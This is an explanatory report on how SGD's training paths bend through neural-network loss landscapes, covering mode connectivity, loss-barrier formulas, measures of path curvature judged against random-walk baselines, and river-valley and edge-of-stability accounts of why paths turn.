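# The curved paths of SGD through neural-network loss landscapes: mode connectivity and loss barriers on straight lines

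## What are a loss landscape, a training path and a loss barrier?

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights in small steps until the network does its task well, usually by stochastic gradient descent (SGD) or a variant of it. A complete list of the weights is a point in a space with one dimension per weight, so a training run traces a path through that space, which can have billions of dimensions.

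The training path usually bends. When two networks of the same design both perform well, averaging their weights often produces a network that performs no better than an untrained one. Yet in many of these cases a curve connects the two networks, and every network along it performs about as well as they do. Researchers study training paths, and the straight lines and curves between networks, to learn why training works and when it is safe to average networks.

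### Loss, gradient and the SGD step

The loss is a number that measures how badly the network does on its training data. Nguyen and Montúfar (2026), in *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow*, write it in the standard way, as an average over n examples:

L(w) = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(G(w, xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here w is the list of all the weights, G(w, xᵢ) is the network's output for the i-th input, yᵢ is the correct answer, and ℓ is the penalty for one example. The penalty may be the squared difference between output and answer. Networks that classify inputs mostly use cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. A network that spreads its probability evenly over ten classes has a cross-entropy of ln 10, about 2.3, and an untrained network typically starts near that value. Some studies of barriers replace the loss with the error,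 which is the share of examples that the network gets wrong.

Since every setting of the weights has a loss, the loss works like a height above the space of weights. This is the loss landscape. Its gradient, ∇L(w), lists the slope in each weight and points in the direction of steepest ascent, so gradient descent steps the opposite way:

w ← w − η∇L(w)

The learning rate η sets the size of the step. Computing the exact gradient requires a slow pass over all the training data, so SGD estimates it from a minibatch, a small random sample of the examples. The estimate is correct on average, though at any given step it almost always has some error. *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2020) uses the term SGD noise for both the random order of the data and the random alterations of the training images. Because of this noise, two runs with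 identical starting weights and settings take different paths.

A training run's trajectory is the sequence of weight vectors it visits, and a checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one point along it. The low-loss weights at the end of a run are called a mode, or solution, even if the run stops short of an exact local minimum, as often happens.

Theorists often replace the steps of gradient descent with a smooth curve by letting the learning rate shrink to zero. The result is gradient flow, dw/dt = −∇L(w). It has no noise and no step size, and for very small networks it has exact solutions.

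### A landscape with two weights

The smallest useful example is a network that multiplies its input by one weight, w₁, and then by another, w₂. The task is to output 1 when the input is 1. With squared error the loss is

L(w₁, w₂) = (1 − w₁w₂)²

*Qualitatively Characterizing Neural Network Optimization Problems* (Goodfellow, Vinyals and Saxe, 2014) uses this loss as a small model of much larger networks, and it is simple enough to check by hand.

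The loss is zero wherever w₁w₂ = 1. Those points form a hyperbola with two separate branches, one where both weights are positive and one where both are negative. Each branch is the floor of a valley. The origin lies between the valleys. The loss there is 1 and the gradient is zero. From the origin, the loss falls along the diagonal w₁ = w₂ and rises along w₁ = −w₂, so the origin is a saddle point. *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks* (2025), a survey of such models, notes that the landscape is nearly flat around the saddle, and training moves slowly there.

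A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. This loss is not convex, since (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both have loss 0, but the point halfway between them, (0, 0), has loss 1. It is non-convex because the network multiplies one weight by the other. A network with a single weight and loss (1 − w)² has a convex landscape. Deep networks also multiply weights together, because they pass the output of one layer of weights through the next, and their landscapes are non-convex too.

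The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, and it describes how fast the slope changes from place to place. For the two-weight loss, its diagonal entries are 2w₂² and 2w₁², and both off-diagonal entries are 4w₁w₂ − 2. Its eigenvalues give the rate of change of the slope along its principal directions, and the largest eigenvalue is the sharpness. At the origin the eigenvalues are 2 and −2, and their opposite signs indicate a saddle. At a solution they are 0 along the valley floor and 2(w₁² + w₂²) across it. The sharpness is 4 at (1, 1) and 8.5 at (2, 0.5), so the valley's sides are steeper in some places than in others.

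Sharpness limits the learning rate. If the learning rate is too high for the sharpness of the valley, gradient descent overshoots the floor by more at each step. In *The Map Behind the Flow*, Hofmann (2026) analyzes this two-weight model with half the loss, which halves the sharpness, and gives the limit as 2 divided by the sharpness. For the loss as written here, the limit is 0.5 at (1, 1) and about 0.24 at (2, 0.5).

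### Why this path is a hyperbola

For the two-weight loss, gradient flow follows a pair of equations:

dw₁/dt = 2w₂(1 − w₁w₂)

dw₂/dt = 2w₁(1 − w₁w₂)

Multiplying the upper equation by 2w₁ and the lower one by 2w₂ turns the left-hand sides into the rates of change of w₁² and w₂² and makes the right-hand sides identical. The two squares therefore change at the same rate, so their difference stays constant. The whole path lies on the curve w₁² − w₂² = c, which is again a hyperbola, with c fixed by the starting weights.

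This also settles where training ends. The endpoint has to lie on the path's hyperbola and on the hyperbola of solutions. Nguyen and Montúfar solve the two conditions together, and for a path into the positive branch the answer is

w₁² = (c + √(c² + 4)) / 2, with w₂ = 1/w₁

A path that starts at (0.5, 0), for example, has c = 0.25 and ends near (1.064, 0.940). At the start only w₂ moves, because with w₂ at zero a small change in w₁ has no effect on the output. By the end both weights are growing at similar rates, and the direction of travel has turned by about 41 degrees. Each point of the valley floor has its own value of c. Zhao, Walters and colleagues use conserved quantities of this kind as coordinates along valleys of solutions in *Symmetries, flat minima, and the conserved quantities of gradient flow* (2022).

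Real training takes finite steps, so it does not exactly conserve w₁² − w₂². Hofmann derives the exact correction, which for the loss used here means that each step of gradient descent multiplies w₁² − w₂² by 1 − 4η²(1 − w₁w₂)². With a learning rate of 0.1 and the same start, the difference of squares shrinks from 0.25 to about 0.20 and the run ends near (1.05, 0.95). This small shift moves the solution toward the flatter part of the valley.

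To test how well such laws hold under SGD in a larger network, Nguyen and Montúfar trained a small character-level language model with plain SGD for 20,000 steps and tracked the matrix versions of w₁² − w₂² in its attention layers. As a control, they tracked the corresponding sums, which no such law keeps constant. Many of the differences drifted less than the sums, but for some of the weights in two of the six layers this held only for the first 5,000 steps. Gradient flow therefore approximates SGD fairly well in some parts of that network and poorly in others, and the approximation gets worse with time.

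### Straight lines and the barrier formulas

To look at the landscape between two settings of the weights, A and B, researchers evaluate the network at points on the straight line that joins them:

w(a) = (1 − a)A + aB, for a between 0 and 1

This is linear interpolation. For each value of a, the experimenter sets the weights to w(a) and measures the loss, without training the network further.

On the straight line from the start of the run above, (0.5, 0), to its end, the loss at a = 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 is 1, 0.72, 0.40, 0.12 and 0. The loss falls steadily along this line, although the training path is up to 0.086 away from it, or about 8% of the line's length.

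A second network starts training from (−0.5, 0), which is across the line w₁ = −w₂ from the first start. This line separates the starts that lead to each branch. The run ends near (−1.064, −0.940), the mirror image of the first solution. The two networks compute the same function because the two minus signs cancel, and both output 1 for an input of 1. The midpoint between them, which is the average of their weights, is the origin. The network there outputs 0 for every input, and its loss is 1, the same as at the start of both runs.

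There can also be a loss barrier on the straight line between two solutions in the same valley. The points (2, 0.5) and (0.5, 2) both have zero loss, but at their midpoint, (1.25, 1.25), the output is about 1.56 instead of 1, so the loss is 0.316.

The loss barrier puts a number on such failures. One common form takes the largest rise of the loss above the value interpolated from the two ends:

max over a of { L((1 − a)A + aB) − [(1 − a)L(A) + aL(B)] }

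*Manifold Metric* (2024) and *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) both use this form. It is a direct measure of non-convexity along the line, since for a convex loss it is always zero. The other common form subtracts the plain average of the two ends:

max over a of L((1 − a)A + aB) − ½[L(A) + L(B)]

Frankle and colleagues use the averaged form with error in place of loss. *BUMP* (Kiss, Muntag and colleagues, 2026) and *Model Merging* (Crisostomi, 2026) state it for the loss, and both require A and B to have about the same loss. When A and B have exactly the same loss, the two formulas give the same barrier. Under either formula, the barrier is 1 between the mirror-image solutions and 0.316 between the pair in one valley.

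The two forms can give different barriers when the losses at the two ends of the line are unequal. On the line from (0.5, 0) to its own endpoint, the loss never rises, but the averaged form gives a barrier of 0.5 because the starting loss of 1 is 0.5 above the average of 1 and 0. The interpolated form gives about 0.001. In this report, "barrier" between two solutions means the interpolated form unless a study's own measure is under discussion.

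Measured barriers are never exactly zero, so each study needs a cut-off. Frankle and colleagues evaluate 30 evenly spaced points on each line and treat a rise in error of less than 2% as no barrier. The peak between two solutions tends to be near the midpoint, as Kiss and colleagues note, so a fairly coarse set of points is enough for most purposes.

Two solutions are mode connected if a continuous path of low loss joins them. This path is usually curved. They are linearly mode connected if the loss stays low along the straight line between them. The solutions (2, 0.5) and (0.5, 2) are mode connected by the valley floor w₂ = 1/w₁, but they are not linearly mode connected. A basin is a region of low loss in which straight lines between solutions have almost no barrier.

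### A bent path and a bent surface

Researchers use "curvature" for both the shape of the loss surface and the shape of the path across it. To avoid confusing the two, we call the surface's curvature "sharpness" and the path's curvature "bend".

The two-weight loss shows that measuring sharpness at the solution cannot replace measuring the path. If training starts at (0.5, 0.5) instead of (0.5, 0), w₁² − w₂² is zero, so the two weights stay equal and the path runs straight along the diagonal to (1, 1), where the sharpness is 4. The path from (0.5, 0) turned by 41 degrees, but the sharpness at its end is almost the same, at 4.03.

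### A barrier on one line and a barrier on every path

Two solutions can be joined by a low-loss path even when the straight line between them has a high barrier. The loss at the midpoint between the solutions (10, 0.1) and (0.1, 10) is about 600, and it grows without limit as the two points move further out along the valley. The valley floor still joins them at zero loss. Zhao, Dehmamy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry*, also derive cases where the barrier on the straight line between two minima has no upper bound.

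The mirror-image solutions, however, cannot be joined by a path of zero loss. Any continuous path from the positive branch to the negative one must pass through w₁ = 0, where the output is 0 and the loss is 1. The straight line through the origin never exceeds that loss, so no curved path has a lower maximum. The same paper proves more generally that the zero-loss weights form two disconnected pieces in two-layer networks without nonlinearities whose weight matrices are square and whose data have full rank.

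Crisostomi describes the question in terms of sublevel sets. The sublevel set at height h contains all weights with a loss of at most h. A path can join two solutions without rising above h exactly when both lie in the same connected piece of this set.

Adding weights can create a path around the barrier. With a second hidden unit, the small network's output is (u₁v₁ + u₂v₂) times the input. If u and v both equal (cos θ, sin θ), the output for an input of 1 is 1 at every angle θ. Turning θ from 0 to 180 degrees therefore moves the network from u₁ = v₁ = 1 to u₁ = v₁ = −1 with zero loss throughout. The straight line between those two points still has a barrier of 1.

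### Lines from the start and lines between ends

Some experiments draw the line from a run's initial weights to its final ones, and others draw it between the final weights of two runs. Results for one kind of line do not apply to the other, mainly because the initial weights have a high loss.

Suppose the loss on a line from the start of training to its end stays at its starting value for nine tenths of the way and drops to zero over the last tenth. This is a plateau, and there is no barrier because the loss never rises. If the loss stayed at that same value between two solutions, there would be a barrier as high as the starting loss. The two-weight runs show the same asymmetry. On the line from (0.5, 0) to the run's own solution, the loss falls all the way. On the line from (0.5, 0) to the other run's solution, on the opposite branch, the loss rises only from 1 to about 1.08 before it falls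 to zero. The line between the two solutions has a barrier of 1.

Lines from the initial weights to the final weights also need their own definition of a barrier. *What can linear interpolation of neural network loss landscapes tell us?* (2021) counts any stretch on which the loss increases. The interpolated formula would miss some of these stretches, because its reference line slopes down from a high loss at the start to a low loss at the end, and a bump can fit underneath it. In *Revisiting "Qualitatively Characterizing Neural Network Optimization Problems"*, Frankle (2020) also draws lines to the final weights from checkpoints saved later in training. The loss at these checkpoints is lower than at initialization, so a region where the loss is as high as it was at initialization counts as a barrier on these lines, but not on a line from the initial weights.

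## How curved is the path that training takes?

No single number describes how much a path bends. The two-weight path from (0.5, 0) turns by 41 degrees but is only 2% longer than the straight line between its ends. A path that zigzags tightly around a straight line can be many times longer than the line while staying close to it.

Measurements also need a baseline, usually a random walk, in which each step goes in a new random direction. In a space with millions of dimensions, two random directions are almost exactly perpendicular, so by Pythagoras's theorem a walk of n steps of length 1 ends about √n from its start. Most of the measures below have exact values for a random walk, and some of them are easy to mistake for signs of order.

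### Path length, angles and acceleration

Tortuosity is the length of a path divided by the straight-line distance between its ends, so a straight path has a tortuosity of 1. Researchers estimate the length by adding up the distances between saved checkpoints, so the result depends on how often they save. A random walk of 10,000 steps has a tortuosity of about 100 if they save every step, but only about 10 if they save every hundredth. SGD steps are noisy too, so comparing tortuosities from runs with different checkpoint spacing is risky. A high value can also come from a long detour or from a lot of jitter.

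Fractal dimension helps distinguish detours from jitter because it relates path length to net displacement over many time lags. *Tunneling the Loss Landscape* (2026) estimates it in a moving window of 20 epochs (passes through the training data). A value near 1 means that displacement grows in proportion to path length. A random walk has a value of 2, because its displacement grows only as the square root of path length.

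Another measure of curvature is the angle between one displacement and the next, which is 0 degrees on a straight path and about 90 in a random walk. Singh, He and colleagues (2024), in *Hallmarks of Optimization Trajectories in Neural Networks*, measured it from epoch to epoch in ResNet-50, an image classifier with about 25 million weights. They trained it with SGD on the ImageNet photo collection for 90 epochs and cut the learning rate tenfold at epochs 30 and 60. Early in training, the angle rose above 90 degrees, so each epoch partly undid the previous epoch's movement. The angle dropped below 90 right after each learning-rate cut. The angles were larger with momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next, and larger still with weight decay added, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every step.

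Such reversals can arise from a large learning rate. In a direction with sharpness λ, each step of gradient descent is 1 − ηλ times the previous one, so the steps alternate in sign once the learning rate η exceeds 1/λ, half the value at which gradient descent diverges. Singh and colleagues prove a related bound that includes weight decay and a simplified form of momentum, and they attribute the obtuse angles to oscillation along the steepest directions. Their proof covers single steps, though, and an epoch of this run has about 5,000. Noise is another possible cause. If the weights jitter independently around a fixed point, successive displacements form an angle of about 120 degrees, because each displacement cancels the random deviation left by the previous one. In either case, an obtuse angle indicates back-and-forth movement and is little evidence of whether the overall route curves.

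Discrete acceleration compares successive displacements by subtraction. Rowan and Murphy-Blanchard (2026), in *Visualizing the Loss Landscapes of Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, define it as

(w_{t+1} − 2w_t + w_{t−1}) / η²

where w_t is the list of weights at step t. This is zero on a straight path at constant speed, but it also picks up changes of speed. To allow for that, they divide its size by the squared speed. The correction is incomplete. On the one-weight loss ½λx², gradient flow runs straight to the minimum at x = 0, yet the corrected acceleration is 1/|x|, which grows without limit as the weight approaches zero. A true measure of bend would keep only the part of the acceleration at right angles to the path. Rowan and Murphy-Blanchard found that the corrected value stayed fairly constant until their networks converged, but this does not establish that the bend was constant.

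### Cosine similarity between checkpoints

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. Singh and colleagues average it over every pair of checkpoints in a training run, so a higher score means the path turned less. Their standard ResNet-50 run scored 0.764, with an accuracy of about 76%. Removing momentum, weight decay or both made the path turn less but also lowered accuracy. The score was 0.901 without momentum (72.6% accuracy), 0.931 without weight decay (70.9%), and 0.979 without either (68.7%).

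This score compares directions as seen from the origin, where all weights are zero, so it doesn't measure straightness. In the two-weight example, a straight line from (0.5, 0) to the solution sweeps through the same 41 degrees as the real path when seen from the origin. A small path far from the origin scores close to 1 however much it twists.

The same problem affects a result about model size. For Pythia, a family of language models with public checkpoints, the score rose from 0.650 at 14 million weights to 0.815 at 12 billion. Singh and colleagues offer an explanation that doesn't require larger models to train along straighter paths. In a layer n units wide, the starting weights have a typical size of 1/√n, while training changes them by an amount on the order of 1/n. As n grows, the change becomes negligible next to the starting weights, so the cosine similarity tends to 1 for a path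 of any shape.

Measuring displacements from the initial weights instead of the origin removes this effect. In a random walk with equal steps, the cosine similarity between the displacements after s and t steps is √(s/t) for s ≤ t, and the average over all pairs is 2/3. If a learning-rate schedule shrinks the steps tenfold after one third of the run and again after two thirds, as the ResNet-50 schedule does, this baseline rises to about 0.81, because the walk barely moves after the first cut.

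Singh and colleagues simulated a walk with shrinking steps and found that the ResNet-50 checkpoints still had more of a common direction than the walk did. They also trained ResNet-50 with AdamW, an optimizer that scales each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients. Four runs that reached 71% to 75% accuracy scored between 0.807 and 0.900 when measured from the start. A fifth run had the steadiest direction, with a score of 0.985, but its weight decay was so strong that it reached only 50.5% accuracy.

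Another experiment tested whether late changes of direction matter for accuracy by freezing most of a network partway through training. A small ResNet for the CIFAR-10 image dataset reached 91.2% accuracy after 160 epochs of normal training. By epoch 40, its weights had a cosine similarity of about 0.9 with their final values, an angle of about 26 degrees. From there, training only the scale and shift weights of the normalization layers, 0.5% of the total, brought accuracy to within 2 percentage points of the full result. Training only those weights from the start gave 54.8%. The other weights normally keep changing direction after epoch 40, but most of that movement was unnecessary for accuracy.

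### Why pictures of the path mislead

A picture of a training path has to reduce millions of dimensions to two, and the choice of axes largely determines the shape that appears. Random axes work poorly because, in a space of 25 million dimensions, a random direction captures only about one five-thousandth of a typical displacement. *Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Neural Nets* (2017) shows that SGD's path looks like a tiny, aimless scribble when both axes are random. If one axis runs from the initial weights to the solution and the other is random, the path looks straight, because the random axis misses nearly all of the sideways movement.

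Goodfellow and colleagues avoided this problem by plotting progress along the start-to-end line against distance from it. Plotted this way, SGD's paths are close to semicircles, but an appendix shows that random walks in many dimensions are too. At any point in such a walk, the displacement so far is almost perpendicular to the displacement still to come. The start, the current point and the end therefore form a nearly right triangle, and by Thales's theorem the current point lies close to a circle whose diameter is the start-to-end line. Since random walks also produce this shape, only the size of the arc is informative.

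For a network trained on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues found that the line captured at least two thirds of the length (norm) of the weight vector throughout training. This standard is lenient because the norm includes the initial weights as well as the distance traveled. The result still shows that the line is a meaningful but incomplete summary of the run.

Principal component analysis (PCA) chooses the axes from the path itself. It finds the direction in which the checkpoints vary most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variance, and so on. Papers often report that one or two components hold most of the variance and conclude that training is low-dimensional. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, showed that this conclusion needs more support. They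 proved that in a long random walk in many dimensions, component k holds a share of the variance equal to

6 / (π²k²)

The formula gives 61% for the first component and 15% for the second, 76% together, even though every step goes in a new direction. This is again because the steps are perpendicular, which makes the inner product of the positions after s and t steps close to the smaller of s and t, whichever random directions the walk took. PCA depends only on these inner products, so it gives nearly the same answer for every such walk. Along component k the walk traces a cosine wave with k half-cycles, and a plot of the first two components is a smooth parabola. A simulation with 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions matched the formula closely.

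These figures apply when the analyst subtracts the average position before the analysis, as is standard. If the analyst instead measures positions from the starting point, the same inner products give the first component a share of 8/π², or 81%.

A curved path can also have most of its variance on the first component. Points spaced evenly along a quarter circle have 96% of their variance there, even though the direction of travel turns by 90 degrees. For a semicircle, where the direction reverses, the share is 84%. The table compares a semicircle with the other two baselines.

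| Measure | Straight path, steady speed | Semicircle | Random walk, equal steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tortuosity over n recorded moves | 1 | 1.57 | √n |
| Angle between successive displacements | 0° | near 0° | 90° |
| Average cosine similarity, measured from the start | 1 | 0.81 | 0.67 |
| Greatest distance from the start-to-end line, relative to its length | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Variance on the first component | 100% | 84% | 61% |
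| The same, without subtracting the average | 100% | 90% | 81% |

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein also compared real training with their formula. They trained a version of ResNet-50 on ImageNet for 150,000 steps, using SGD with momentum, and analyzed 1,500 consecutive steps at the beginning, middle and end. The variance followed the random-walk pattern except in the first component, where it was larger than the formula predicts, especially at the end. A random walk with a steady drift in one direction produces this pattern.

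Their analysis also explains which directions dominate such plots. In a direction with high sharpness, the slope soon stops the noise from carrying the weights further. In a direction with low sharpness, the weights can keep drifting, so even a few of these directions can dominate the principal components of a long run.

### Measurements from 2026

Several recent studies report paths that are close to one-dimensional. The baselines support some of these claims better than others.

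Xu (2026), in *Optimizer-Induced Low-Dimensional Drift and Transverse Dynamics in Transformer Training*, trained a transformer with 51 million weights for 10,000 steps with AdamW, on short stories mixed with a small memory task. In each block of layers, the first principal component of the path accounted for 78% to 81% of the variance, and Xu calls the path "overwhelmingly one-dimensional". But the analysis does not subtract the average position, so a random walk would also score 81%, and the figure is not evidence of a preferred direction.

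The change in direction during the run is more informative. Xu computed the main direction of movement separately for the first 4,000 steps and the remaining 6,000. The absolute cosine similarity between the two was 0.32 in both runs, which corresponds to an angle of 71 degrees. A straight path would give 0 degrees, and a random walk would give almost exactly 90. The main direction is a principal component, which has no sign, so the true turn could also be 109 degrees. Xu found that movement along the main direction of the whole run reversed around step 5,000, which favors the larger angle.

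Part of this turn may come from a change to the loss rather than from ordinary training. At step 4,000, where the two phases meet, Xu doubled the weight of the memory task. But some of the turning began earlier. In moving windows of about 2,000 steps, alignment with the early direction fell from 0.83 to 0.61 before any window included step 4,000.

Xu also repeated the training with SGD and found almost perfectly straight paths, with 100% of the variance on the first component. He attributes the difference to AdamW's scaling of each weight's step. But the SGD networks barely learned. AdamW brought the loss on held-out text down to 1.59, while SGD reached 5.10 with momentum and 8.12 without it. Weight decay alone could account for the straight paths. It would shrink every weight by about 0.5% per step at the full learning rate of the run with momentum, and a network whose weights mostly shrink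 moves straight toward the origin. So these runs do not show that successful SGD training follows a straighter path than AdamW training does.

The evidence is stronger in *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* (2026), also by Xu. In grokking, a network fits its training examples early but gives correct answers to new ones only much later. Xu trained transformers with about 290,000 weights on arithmetic with remainders, again with AdamW, and applied PCA to each attention matrix, this time subtracting the average. The first component held 68% to 83% of the variance, compared with 61% for a long random walk, and the results were 5 to 20 standard deviations above his own simulated walks. So these paths do have a preferred direction. But the percentages don't justify Xu's description of them as "rank-1", or confined to a single line, because the first component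 would hold 84% of the variance even for a semicircle.

Rowan and Murphy-Blanchard report the highest shares of variance in the first two components. They used Adam to train physics-informed networks, which are trained to satisfy a differential equation instead of fitting a dataset. The networks had only a few hundred weights, and each of two problems was run with two versions of the loss. On a one-dimensional equation, the first two components held 78.7% and 16.4% of the variance with one loss, and 79.7% and 12.5% with the other. For a twisted elastic disk, the shares were 91.8% and 4.7%, and 90.0% and 6.2%. The path lies mostly in a plane in all four cases, with the two components totaling 92% to 97% of the variance, against 76% for a random walk. The random walk is a less natural comparison here, though, because these runs evaluated the loss at the same points every time and so had no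 minibatch noise. A smooth path that lies almost entirely in a plane can also still curve within it.

The same baselines apply to reports of nearly straight training, including those from reinforcement learning on language models.

### Rescaling the weights changes the bend

All of these measures depend on the coordinates. Many networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that multiplying the weights and bias that feed a ReLU by a positive number γ, and dividing its outgoing weights by γ, leaves the network's function unchanged. This rescaling does change the distances between checkpoints.

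The two-weight network can also be rescaled without changing its output, by replacing (w₁, w₂) with (γw₁, w₂/γ). Rescaling every point of the path from (0.5, 0) with γ = 10 raises the total turn from 41 to about 89 degrees, while γ = 0.1 reduces it to half a degree. The network computes the same sequence of functions in all three cases, so the bend is a property of the path in the optimizer's coordinates, not of those functions. Gradient descent would not follow the rescaled paths by itself, because its steps also depend on the coordinates. Some symmetries leave the bend unchanged, such as reordering the hidden units in the same way at every checkpoint, which preserves all distances and angles.

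The path can also be measured in the outputs of a hidden layer instead of the weights. Krishnagopal (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Representation Formation*, records how these outputs vary together over a fixed set of examples and measures the distance between the patterns from checkpoint to checkpoint. For a small network that could move along only 24 random directions in weight space, the average tortuosity was 2.08 with SGD and 2.66 with Adam. It was lower with two methods that adjust each step to its effect on the network, averaging 1.99 with the one that accounts for changes in the output and 1.90 with the one that accounts for changes in the hidden layer. All runs stopped at 72% validation accuracy, so differences in performance do not explain the gap between SGD and Adam.

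These values are not comparable with a tortuosity in weight space, and they also have the coordinate problem, since rescaling a single hidden unit still changes the measured distances. But they can be compared between tasks within one experimental design. Krishnagopal trained networks to decide whether an even or odd number of selected inputs were positive, and stopped each run when validation accuracy reached 75%. With one selected input the tortuosity was 1.01, almost a straight path. With two, three and four inputs it was 1.72, 1.87 and 4.18. In a separate experiment that controlled for the number of inputs, networks with more tortuous paths changed more over a further 30 epochs of training, whereas the straight-line distance between start and end did not predict this change.

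## Why does the path bend?

During most of a training run, the gradient points almost straight across a valley in the loss landscape. Movements across the valley mostly cancel out, so lasting progress comes from movements along the valley floor, which add up. The path bends when it reaches the floor from the valley wall, and after that it bends wherever the floor does.

### Steep walls and a gentle floor

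Liu and Hu (2025), in *Mpemba Effect in Large-Language Model Training Dynamics*, describe the simplest version of this landscape with two coordinates:

L(x, y) = ½a(y)x² + c(y)

Here y is the position along the floor, x is the distance from the floor, c(y) is the floor's height and a(y) is the sharpness of the walls. Researchers call this kind of landscape a river valley and its floor the river.

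Suppose that a is 100 everywhere and c(y) = −y, so the floor drops by 1 for every unit of y. At x = 0.1 and y = 0, the loss is 0.5 and the gradient is (10, −1), so a step of gradient descent points 84 degrees away from the direction of the floor. With a learning rate of 0.015, the step lands on the opposite wall, at x = −0.05 and y = 0.015, and the loss falls to 0.11. The next step crosses back to x = 0.025 and y = 0.03. After ten steps, x is about 0.0001 and y is 0.15. Most of the early drop in loss came from the change in x, but from then on only movement along y can lower the loss noticeably.

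Each step multiplies x by 1 − ηa, so if the learning rate η is above the usual limit of 2/a, or 0.02 here, every step takes the weights further from the floor. At η = 0.021, the distance grows by 10% per step. Each step moves the weights only η along the floor, so the steepest wall limits how fast training can follow the gentlest slope.

The floor in this formula is a straight line, x = 0. In a neural network it usually curves, because the output depends on products of weights. Song, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Through the River*, illustrate this by tilting the two-weight valley slightly:

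L(w₁, w₂) = ½(w₁w₂ − 1)² + log(1 + exp(−w₁))

The floor still runs close to the hyperbola w₂ = 1/w₁, but now the loss falls slowly as w₁ grows. The hyperbola turns by 31 degrees between w₁ = 1 and w₁ = 2, so an optimizer that stays near the floor has to turn with it.

*Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2024) defines a river, in any number of dimensions, as a curve along which the gradient points in the flattest direction of the Hessian. The paper proves that gradient flow starting nearby first descends to the river and then follows it at almost the speed of a flow confined to it. The proof requires the river to turn slowly. The path stays closer to the river when the river turns more slowly and its walls are steeper.

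### Measuring the loss between steps

In *A Walk with SGD*, Xing, Arpit and colleagues (2018) looked for such valleys by training VGG-11, an image classifier, on CIFAR-10 with a learning rate of 0.1. For each step, they computed the loss on the whole training set at ten points along the line from the old weights to the new ones.

The first experiment used gradient descent on the full training set, which has no minibatch noise. After about 15 steps, the loss along the line between successive steps dipped and then rose again, and the cosine between successive gradients approached −1. Each step crossed a valley, and the next crossed back. With SGD on batches of 100 images, the loss still dipped between steps, but the cosines were less negative. The weights also ended up further from their starting point, about 1.7 away after 40 steps, compared with 1.4 for gradient descent. Larger batches made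 the cosines more negative, while changing the learning rate had little effect on them.

SGD rarely crossed a loss barrier during training. Xing and colleagues counted a barrier whenever the loss on the straight line between the weights before and after a step rose above its value at both ends. They found no barriers in epoch 1 or epoch 10, five in epoch 25, and 13 in epoch 100, out of 450 steps per epoch. The barriers near the end of training were small compared with the loss then.

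They also tracked the lowest point on each line, which they call the valley floor. The loss there fell steadily under gradient descent but went up and down under SGD. They conclude that the floor has barriers of its own, and that SGD passes above them because large steps keep it high on the valley walls. Halving the learning rate to 0.05 lowered SGD's average height above the floor from 0.0625 to 0.0102 in the first epoch, and from 0.0104 to 0.0035 in epoch 25.

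The evidence for the valley is stronger than the evidence for barriers on its floor. The lowest point on a line is a minimum in only one direction, and noise pushes the weights off the floor in many others. Even in a bowl without barriers, noisy steps would make the loss at this point rise and fall. If the floor had barriers, SGD with a small learning rate should run into them, but Xing and colleagues did not see it cross any. They suggest that it finds other directions in which the loss can keep falling.

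### Oscillation can steer the path

Bouncing between the walls also affects movement along the floor. In the valley formula, the slope in the y direction is

∂L/∂y = c′(y) + ½a′(y)x²

The second term is the same on both walls, so it does not cancel when x changes sign. It pushes the weights toward wider parts of the valley. Suppose the floor falls with a slope of 1 and the sharpness of the walls rises by 100 per unit of distance. An oscillation with an average x² of 0.01 then removes half of the downhill slope, and one with an average x² of 0.02 removes all of it.

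This effect matters in neural networks because their sharpness tends to rise during training until it reaches the stability limit, 2/η. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021) reports that gradient descent then starts to oscillate but neither diverges nor stalls. The sharpness hovers around 2/η while the loss keeps falling over the long run, a regime called the edge of stability. When the experimenters lowered the learning rate, which raises the limit, the sharpness immediately began to rise and continued until it reached the new limit.

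Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, explain this as negative feedback. When the sharpness passes 2/η, the oscillation grows. A large oscillation pushes the weights toward lower sharpness, as in the valley formula, and once the sharpness is below the limit the oscillation shrinks again. To find the average path, they average the gradient over the oscillation:

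dw/dt = −η[∇L(w) + ½σ²∇S(w)]

S(w) is the sharpness and σ² is the mean square of the oscillation. When the sharpness is at the limit and the loss gradient would raise it further, only one value of σ² keeps it there, so the experimenter does not have to measure σ². With that value, the equation removes the part of the gradient that would increase the sharpness. The resulting smooth curve is the central flow.

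For example, suppose the floor is a plane with coordinates y and z, the loss falls equally fast in both directions, and the sharpness rises only with y. While the sharpness is below the stability limit, the path runs diagonally across the plane. Once the sharpness reaches the limit, the oscillation cancels the movement in y but not in z, so the path turns 45 degrees and the loss falls half as fast.

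Cohen and colleagues tested the central flow on several architectures, including a vision transformer trained on part of CIFAR-10 with full-batch gradient descent and a learning rate of 0.01. In that experiment, the sharpness reached its limit of 200 around step 2,900, and a second Hessian eigenvalue reached it around step 3,600. Ordinary gradient flow matched the path well up to step 2,900 and then moved steadily away from it, while the central flow stayed close. The learning rate therefore affects the route as well as the speed, since it determines which regions are too sharp to enter.

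The central flow is less accurate at very high learning rates and after large spikes in the loss, and it does not yet cover SGD. But minibatch noise can steer the path in a similar way. In Liu and Hu's model, noise makes the weights drift as if the valley floor had height c(y) + ½η ln a(y), so narrow stretches are effectively higher.

### Does learning happen in the sharpest directions?

The gradient points mostly across the valley, and Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer (2018) proposed in *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace* that most of the learning happens there too, at least for networks that sort inputs into k classes. The Hessian of such a network typically has about k eigenvalues that are much larger than the rest. Their eigenvectors span the dominant subspace, and all the directions perpendicular to it form the bulk subspace.

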